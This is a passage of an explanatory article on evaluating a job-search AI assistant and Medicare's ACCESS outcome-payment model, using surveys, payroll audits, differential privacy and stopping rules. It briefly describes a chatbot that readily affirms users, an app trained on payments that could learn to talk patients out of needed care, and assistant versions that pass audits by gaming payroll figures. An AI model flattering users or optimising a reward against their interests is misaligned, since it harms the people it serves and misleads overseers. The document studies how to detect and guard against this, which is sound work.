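Choosing a good moment to survey people requires even more data. BITE, the browser extension that asked people to rate a chatbot's answer again after a related email arrived, had to read their chats and the emails they opened. It also logged the websites they visited, with times and page titles. Gebreegziabher and colleagues kept the browsing history on each person's device and asked permission to share only the part recorded between the chat and the email. Most of the eight participants had few concerns, though one called the research "a bit personal".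 People who mind such software are unlikely to have volunteered to install it.

The surveys also changed the people who took them. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them notice how readily the chatbot affirmed them. Noticing this may be good for the user, but their later ratings no longer represent those of people who weren't surveyed.

Estimating a user's mood from their messages is in one respect more intrusive than asking about it. A user can skip a question about depression, but can't decline an inference they don't know anyone is making.

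### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | How it works | What remains exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure research environment | Approved researchers analyze records on the agency's computers, and staff check whatever leaves | The agency, or a government that controls it, can still open the files | Slow approval; a trained model is much harder to check than a table |
| Federated computation | Each institution runs the calculation on its own data and sends out only summaries | Summaries of small groups can reveal individuals | Difficult when one person's chats and wages are in different places |
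| Differential privacy | Someone adds random noise, so that no result depends much on any one person | The original data, unless the noise goes in before collection | Less precise results |

Ordinary federated computation suits hospitals that each hold complete records for their own patients. Here, the operator has the conversations and the tax agency has the earnings, so someone must still match them. To compare two versions of the assistant, the operator could send the agency only a list of users and the version each one had, and the agency could send back the average earnings for each version. The agency would learn who uses the assistant but would not see any conversations.

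Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). It guarantees mathematically that changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where ε is a privacy parameter. When ε is 1, that factor is about 2.7, and a smaller ε gives more privacy.

One way to meet the guarantee is to randomize each person's answer before anyone collects it. Asked whether the user has a job, the user's phone gives the true answer with probability

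e ÷ (1 + e) ≈ 73 percent

and the opposite answer otherwise. Nobody can be sure about any individual, but the operator can still estimate the average. Any real difference between two groups shrinks to 0.73 − 0.27 ≈ 0.46 of its size. If half of the users have jobs, the randomized answers vary as much as the true ones did, so the operator needs

1 ÷ 0.462² ≈ 4.7

times as many people for the same precision. Detecting a one-point improvement in employment would take about 183,000 users per version instead of 39,000. For rarer outcomes the cost is higher. If only 10 percent of users have jobs, the operator needs about 11 times as many people.

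The other way is for a trusted agency to collect the true answers, calculate the average and add noise only to that. With 10,000 people and ε at 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.014 percentage points. Chance differences in who is sampled already contribute 0.5 points, so the added noise is negligible, and including eight more people would offset it.

Protecting privacy therefore reduces accuracy much less for group-level evaluation than for individual rewards. If the operator attached randomized answers to conversations, 27 percent of the rewards would be wrong. Each new answer about the same person also reveals more about them. To keep a total ε of 1 over eight quarterly reports, the phone would have to randomize each answer so heavily that every quarter's estimate would need about 257 times the usual sample. An agency publishing eight averages under the same limit would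 add only about 0.11 points of noise to each.

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) offers an intermediate option for training, which limits how much each example can change a model and adds noise to every update. This also limits what the model can memorize. It loses less accuracy than randomizing every answer, but somebody must hold the true conversations and earnings together while training runs, just as somebody must hold the true earnings to compute a noisy average. The guarantee covers only the calculation's output, so it would not have stopped officials from opening the Social Security files. Of the methods here, only randomizing answers on the user's phone still protects people when they can't trust whoever collects the data.

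## Using both sources together and checking one against the other

An operator can link survey answers to administrative records for a few hundred randomly chosen users instead of for everybody. This exposes far fewer people's records, and it is enough to correct a survey of thousands and to notice when training has badly distorted the answers.

### A procedure for the job-search assistant

1. *Choose which source to reward and which to hold back.* The survey is the more practical reward here, because answers arrive within weeks and cover freelance work. The operator then keeps payroll records out of training and uses them only as a check. A program that treats high blood pressure could do the reverse, rewarding the readings and holding back a question about how patients feel. The two sources should go wrong for different reasons. A survey in the app and a survey by email would share most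 of their errors.
2. *Keep the assistant away from both.* Someone else sends the survey, on a date the assistant doesn't know, and the assistant never fills in a form that feeds the payroll file. Audit results stay out of the training data.
3. *Randomize a comparison group.* Before asking anyone for consent to link records, the operator assigns a random share of new users to an older version that no longer changes. If employment rises equally in both groups, the cause is probably the job market.
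4. *Audit a random sample of each group*, including people who ignored the survey. Staff who pick out suspicious cases will find more errors but won't learn how common errors are.
5. *Write down before launch how much disagreement will stop training*, and who has the power to stop it.

### Correcting a survey with 500 audits

Suppose 10,000 users answer the survey and 62 percent say they have work. The operator draws 500 of them at random and obtains their payroll records. Of these, 40 people (8 percent) say they have work but have no recorded wages, and 15 (3 percent) have recorded wages but say they have no work. The corrected employment rate is

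62 − (8 − 3) = 57 percent

Chance enters this figure in two places. The survey has a standard error of

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.49 percentage points

For the audit, score each person 1 if only the survey shows work, −1 if only the record does, and 0 if the two agree. The scores average 0.05, and their variance is 0.08 + 0.03 − 0.05² = 0.1075. The correction therefore has a standard error of

√(0.1075 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.47 percentage points

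and together they give √(0.49² + 1.47²) ≈ 1.5 points. The 500 records alone would give √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.2 points, and the operator would need about 1,000 records to do as well without the survey.

The survey helps because the two sources rarely disagree, and the audit only has to estimate how often they do, instead of how many people have jobs. If they disagreed about more than roughly a quarter of people, the operator would do better to ignore the survey and use only the 500 records. Collecting more survey answers would hardly help, since nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the audit, but auditing 2,000 people instead of 500 would cut the standard error to about 0.9 points.

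In two-phase sampling, statisticians measure many people cheaply, then measure a random subset of them carefully. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to cases where the cheap measurement is a machine-learning model's prediction. An operator could use it with a model that guesses from conversations who has found work. The method still works if the guesses are biased, as long as the carefully measured subset is a random sample and its measurements are accurate.

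To compare two versions of the assistant, the operator needs a separate correction for each. Suppose 65 percent of the new version's users say they have work, compared with 62 percent of the old version's, but audits find a net overstatement of 9 points for the new version and 5 for the old. The corrected rates are 56 and 57 percent, so the new version no longer appears better. The difference between the corrected rates has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the operator still can't tell which version is better, but the survey result was a poor reason to prefer the new one.

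The 57 percent also describes only people who answered. If the 10,000 answers came from 16,000 users, and an audit of the other 6,000 finds that 45 percent have recorded wages, the rate for everyone is

(10,000 × 57 + 6,000 × 45) ÷ 16,000 = 52.5 percent

The Job Corps evaluators found their nonresponse problem by checking their survey against administrative records. An operator who needs consent to link records will also lose some people from the audit, so it helps to report how many refused in each group.

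### Investigating the disputed cases

The 57 percent figure estimates what the payroll file would have shown for all 10,000 people, including the file's mistakes. Freelancers don't appear in the payroll file, so an operator who always believed the file over the self-report would treat their truthful reports of work as false.

Suppose an interviewer contacts all 55 people whose answers and records disagree, without knowing which version of the assistant they used, and asks to see a payslip or an invoice. Of the 40 with no recorded wages, 25 turn out to be freelancing or working in another state, and 15 have no work. Of the 15 with recorded wages who said they weren't working, 10 do have jobs, perhaps a few hours a week that they didn't think counted. The other 5 had left their jobs before the survey, or the operator had matched them to a stranger. The survey's real errors are then 15 people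 who wrongly claimed to have work and 10 who wrongly denied it, so the corrected rate is

62 − (3 − 2) = 61 percent

with a standard error of about 1.1 points. The survey was nearly right, and believing the records would have made the estimate worse. If only 5 of the 40 had been able to show real work, the answer would have stayed at 57.

Some people won't want to show an interviewer their payslips. If 10 of the 55 refuse, their cases could move the estimate by up to 2 points, and the operator should report that range instead of guessing.

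The two sources can also agree and both be wrong. A person might hide a cash job from both the tax office and the survey, or report a training allowance as a job when the payroll file also lists it. The interviewer should therefore check some of the 445 undisputed cases as well. A handful of checks would give little reassurance, since even finding no errors in 50 cases would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 6 percent.

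### Deciding when to stop

The number to monitor is how much more the new version's users overstate their employment than the comparison group's users do. Both groups appear in the same payroll file, so its gaps mostly cancel unless the assistant changes what kind of work people find. With 500 audits in each group, this difference has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.1075 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

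A rule that stops training when the difference reaches 4 points would give a false alarm in about 3 percent of audits and catch a true difference of 6 points about 80 percent of the time. To detect a true difference of 2 points as reliably, the operator would need a lower threshold and a sample of about 4,200 per group. Audits of 500 can catch large distortions but will usually miss small ones, so the operator should also pool the results of successive audits.

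The operator should set the limit in advance, for the same reason it should choose the main source in advance. When the rule triggers, the operator should return users to the earlier version while someone investigates. Rewording the survey until it agrees with the records would only remove the warning.

### What a disagreement might mean

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | Test that separates them |
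|---|---|---|---|
| Survey reports up, payroll records flat | More users are freelancing or working across a state border | Users exaggerate more, or the disappointed ones have stopped answering | Ask a random sample for payslips and invoices; compare the recorded wages of people who did and didn't answer |
| Payroll records up, survey reports flat | People have moved from cash jobs to payroll jobs | The assistant pushes people into jobs that end within days, or its users have become easier to match to the file | Ask about earlier cash work; compare match rates between versions; add up earnings over the next year |
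| Both up, a third measure such as unpaid bills flat | Debts take time to pay off, or the sample is too small to detect a change | Both measures count jobs that pay too little or don't last | Calculate the smallest change the third measure could detect, then follow both random groups for longer |

The second pattern resembles the result of the health training grants, where only the records showed higher earnings. When researchers doubted the anemia codes, they used transfusions as a third measure. Patient surveys served the same purpose for English hospitals' waiting times.

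More than one explanation can be true. A version that encourages freelancing may also encourage exaggeration, so the test should estimate how much of the disagreement comes from each.

### Medicare's ACCESS model

Medicare's ACCESS program pays for outcomes measured by both clinical readings and patients' self-reports. It began on July 5, 2026, and will run for ten years. Sutton and Shiff (2025), in *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*, explain that Medicare usually pays for particular activities, which can limit innovation and raise costs. Under ACCESS, an organization can treat patients with apps, connected devices, video visits or AI-guided exercise, but it earns the full amount only if enough patients meet health targets.

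CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* contains the rules for the period up to the end of 2027.

| Group of conditions | Measures with a target | Maximum payment per patient in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, obesity, prediabetes and related risks | Blood pressure and weight; cholesterol or blood sugar for patients with those problems | $360 |
| Diabetes, kidney disease, heart disease | The same, with some stricter targets | $420 |
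| Chronic joint, bone or muscle pain | Patients' answers about pain and what they can do | $180 |
| Depression and anxiety | Patients' answers to a questionnaire on each | $180 |

A patient with high blood pressure must lower the upper reading by 15 mmHg or get it below 130. (CMS's earlier material used a drop of 10.) A patient who starts at 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, must improve by 5 points. Patients who miss any one of their targets count as failures. If a patient had four targets and an 80 percent chance of meeting each, independently of the others, the chance of success would be

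0.8⁴ ≈ 41 percent

### What the 50 percent threshold rewards

CMS withholds half of the annual payment until the year is over. An organization receives the full payment if at least 50 percent of its patients succeed. Below that threshold, CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* sets the organization's share of the full payment at its success rate divided by 50 percent, but never less than half. If 40 percent of patients succeed, the organization earns 80 percent of the full payment.

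For an organization with 100 new patients in the high blood pressure group, Medicare pays at most $28,800, which is 80 percent of the $360 per patient. Patients owe the rest, though organizations may waive it. Under the formula, each additional success between 25 and 50 adds 2 percent of Medicare's maximum, or $576, and additional successes outside that range add nothing.

The threshold lets an organization accept difficult patients without having to succeed with all of them, and CMS points out that targets based on each patient's starting point make it less tempting to avoid people who are far from a healthy reading. But an organization that expects 50 successes among 100 patients can also give up on the other 50, who would probably be the ones with the most targets to meet. CMS can counter this by expelling organizations with very poor results. It also plans to publish each organization's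 results, adjusted for how sick its patients are, and says the threshold will rise with each year of participation.

People who quit or disappear still count as failures, so the job-search assistant can't raise its score by letting people drop out. Similarly, an organization that let unhappy patients leave would lower its success rate.

Comparing patients with their own starting point creates another problem, because people tend to enroll when their readings are bad. Suppose patients' usual blood pressures average 140 with a standard deviation of 10, and a reading differs from a patient's usual level by a random error with a standard deviation of 8. The shrinkage factor from the optimizer's curse is then 100 ÷ 164 ≈ 0.61. A patient who enrolls with a reading of 160 has an expected usual level of

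140 + 0.61 × 20 ≈ 152

so about 8 of the required 15 points would disappear without any treatment.

Organizations also have some choice of date. CMS's application document had required final results at the end of the year even from patients who met their targets early, to make sure the improvement lasted. Under the rules now in force, an organization can submit final questionnaires up to 180 days early, or final blood pressure readings up to 90 days early, and a later decline doesn't cancel the success. Suppose a depressed patient who hasn't really improved has a 30 percent chance of a good enough score on any given day. An organization that asked four times, well apart, and sent in the first good score would have a

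1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76 percent

chance of a success. Job-training centers did something similar when they closed cases on a day when the client had work. CMS still collects the later scores for monitoring and audits, so it could look for organizations whose patients often get worse after an early success.

### The penalty for duplicate care

A second rule reduces payment when patients also start similar treatment elsewhere at Medicare's expense. An organization avoids the reduction if at least 90 percent of its patients receive none of the listed services from another provider. If only 80 percent meet that condition, it earns 80 ÷ 90, or 89 percent, of the full amount. The reduction can't exceed 25 percent.

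The rule discourages an organization from collecting a fee for someone's back pain while a physical therapist treats it. It also gives the organization a reason to talk patients out of seeing a physical therapist, even when they need one. An app that talks to patients every day would have many opportunities to dissuade them, and training it on payments could teach it to do so. Patients would keep the right to see anyone, but few would know why the app was so confident that they didn't need a physical therapist.

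For depression and anxiety, CMS's original list of substitute services included individual psychotherapy with another provider. The current list drops it but adds psychiatric diagnostic evaluations. Therapists often bill for an evaluation when they meet a new patient, so an organization may still lose money when its patient starts therapy elsewhere.

According to CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026), only the larger of the two cuts, for poor outcomes and for duplicate care, applies. An organization that has already lost 20 percent because of poor outcomes could let 28 percent of its patients receive duplicate care without losing anything more. CMS did this to keep penalties from compounding, but as a result the cut for duplicate care has the least effect on the organizations whose patients are doing worst.

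### Who takes the measurements

CMS prevents organizations from handling some measurements themselves but not others. It requires blood pressure readings to come from a validated cuff that transmits the time and source of each reading, and it prohibits typing the values in by hand. Each submission must average at least three readings. These rules make readings hard to fabricate, although someone other than the patient could wear the cuff. For weight, by contrast, patients may report their own readings from a home scale.

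The organizations administer the questionnaires. They can't change the wording, and CMS can inspect the version patients see, but the patient is still answering questions about her depression for the company that treats it and earns more if she improves. The starting score also affects payment. A new patient who scores 10 on the depression questionnaire can bring in up to $180, while one who scores below 10 on both questionnaires can bring in at most $90, and only with a referral and a history of depression. CMS could check whether unusually many starting scores are exactly 10, as researchers in New Zealand checked for suspicious waiting times.

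An accurate reading can also reflect bad care. The target of a blood pressure below 130 has no lower limit, so an organization could meet it by giving an elderly patient so much medication that she faints. CMS says it will look for excessive treatment in insurance claims, where an injury from a fall would also appear.

CMS requires the organization to submit one self-report but pays nothing extra for a good result. At the end of treatment, patients with pain, depression or anxiety rate how much they have changed on a seven-point scale from "very much improved" to "very much worse". CMS uses these answers to check whether the targets on the other questionnaires correspond to improvements that patients notice. If most people whose depression score fell by 5 points said they felt no better, the target would be too low.

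Checking one answer against the other is a good use of a second source, but the same organization collects both, often at about the same time. A patient who wants to please the organization may report improvement on both. CMS could have a separate contractor ask a random sample of patients both sets of questions.

### The comparison group, and no results yet

In the first year, CMS also randomly assigns to a control group about 10 percent of the people who try to enroll. They keep ordinary Medicare care but can't join for 12 months. CMS makes the assignment itself, so an organization can't send its least promising applicants to the control group.

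Splitting people 90 to 10 lets most of them into the program but costs precision. The evaluation needs

(1 ÷ 0.9 + 1 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 4 ≈ 2.8

times as many people as it would with an even split. The control group also has no effect on what an individual organization earns. Organizations can therefore be paid for improvements that would have happened anyway, even if the evaluation later finds that the program as a whole did nothing.

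The evaluators plan to compare the groups using insurance claims, surveys and other data. Organizations won't send readings for people in the control group, so CMS would have to collect them separately to learn how far blood pressure falls without the program. The surveys share a weakness with the Facebook deactivation studies, because people in the control group know they didn't get into the program.

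No final outcomes exist as of early December 2026, because patients who joined on the first day can't have a final pain or depression score on file before about January 2027, or a final blood pressure reading before April. Meanwhile, the program is growing. PALTmed (2026), a medical association, reported in April that most of the organizations accepted by then had never served Medicare patients. By September there were 160 organizations, and insurers covering 165 million people had pledged to adopt similar payments, according to health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., quoted in *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026). That month, CMS announced that it would add heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use and tobacco in spring 2027 (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). Medicare is also mailing patients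 letters about the program, according to NCPA's *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026).

Recruiting patients before there are results is reasonable, since the evaluation needs patients. The payment rules are untested, and insurers that copy them now won't find out whether they work for their own members unless they also randomize.

### When the check becomes a target

If the operator of the job-search assistant discards every version that fails the payroll audit, the remaining versions will be those that do well on payroll audits, whatever the reason. The operator has then optimized against the payroll records without ever training on them.

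Some versions will survive by luck. The stopping rule misses a true difference of 6 points about one time in five. If every new version has this fault and the operator keeps retraining until one passes, the chance that at least one of ten passes is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent

The operator can catch most of these by auditing the passing version a second time, with a fresh random sample, and by recording how many versions failed before it.

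Another safeguard is to reveal less about the held-back data. In *The Reusable Holdout* (2015), Dwork and colleagues used differential privacy to do this. Analysts send their results to a program that compares them with the held-back data, adding some random noise to the comparison. The program confirms when the two agree and otherwise returns a noisy version of the held-back result. Analysts can then use the same held-back data many more times before they start fitting its quirks.

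Neither safeguard helps if a version passes because it actually raises the payroll figures without helping people, for example by recommending temp jobs that end after a month. Those jobs would also appear in every fresh sample of payroll records. The operator needs a different measure to find them, and that measure will also start to become less reliable once the operator uses it to choose between versions.

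ACCESS may provide an example. Organizations can currently choose whether to submit a 12-question survey of how well patients with depression or anxiety function in daily life, and the answers don't affect payment. CMS is considering a paid target for daily functioning and will use the survey data to design it. Functioning is arguably closer to what patients care about than a symptom score, so the change could improve the target. But CMS would lose an independent check on whether patients with better symptom scores also function better in daily life, and would need to replace it.

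A check loses its value faster the more often the operator uses it and the more it reveals. Training adjusts an assistant to the survey thousands of times, while a quarterly audit that can only lead to an order to stop applies far weaker pressure. The operator can reduce the pressure further by having an outside team interview 200 random users once a year about their work, money and health, and by keeping the answers from the engineers. If the interviews show that users are worse off, the operator will have to act on them, which also selects for assistants that do well in the interviews. But this happens only once a year, and the outside team can change the questions before the next round.
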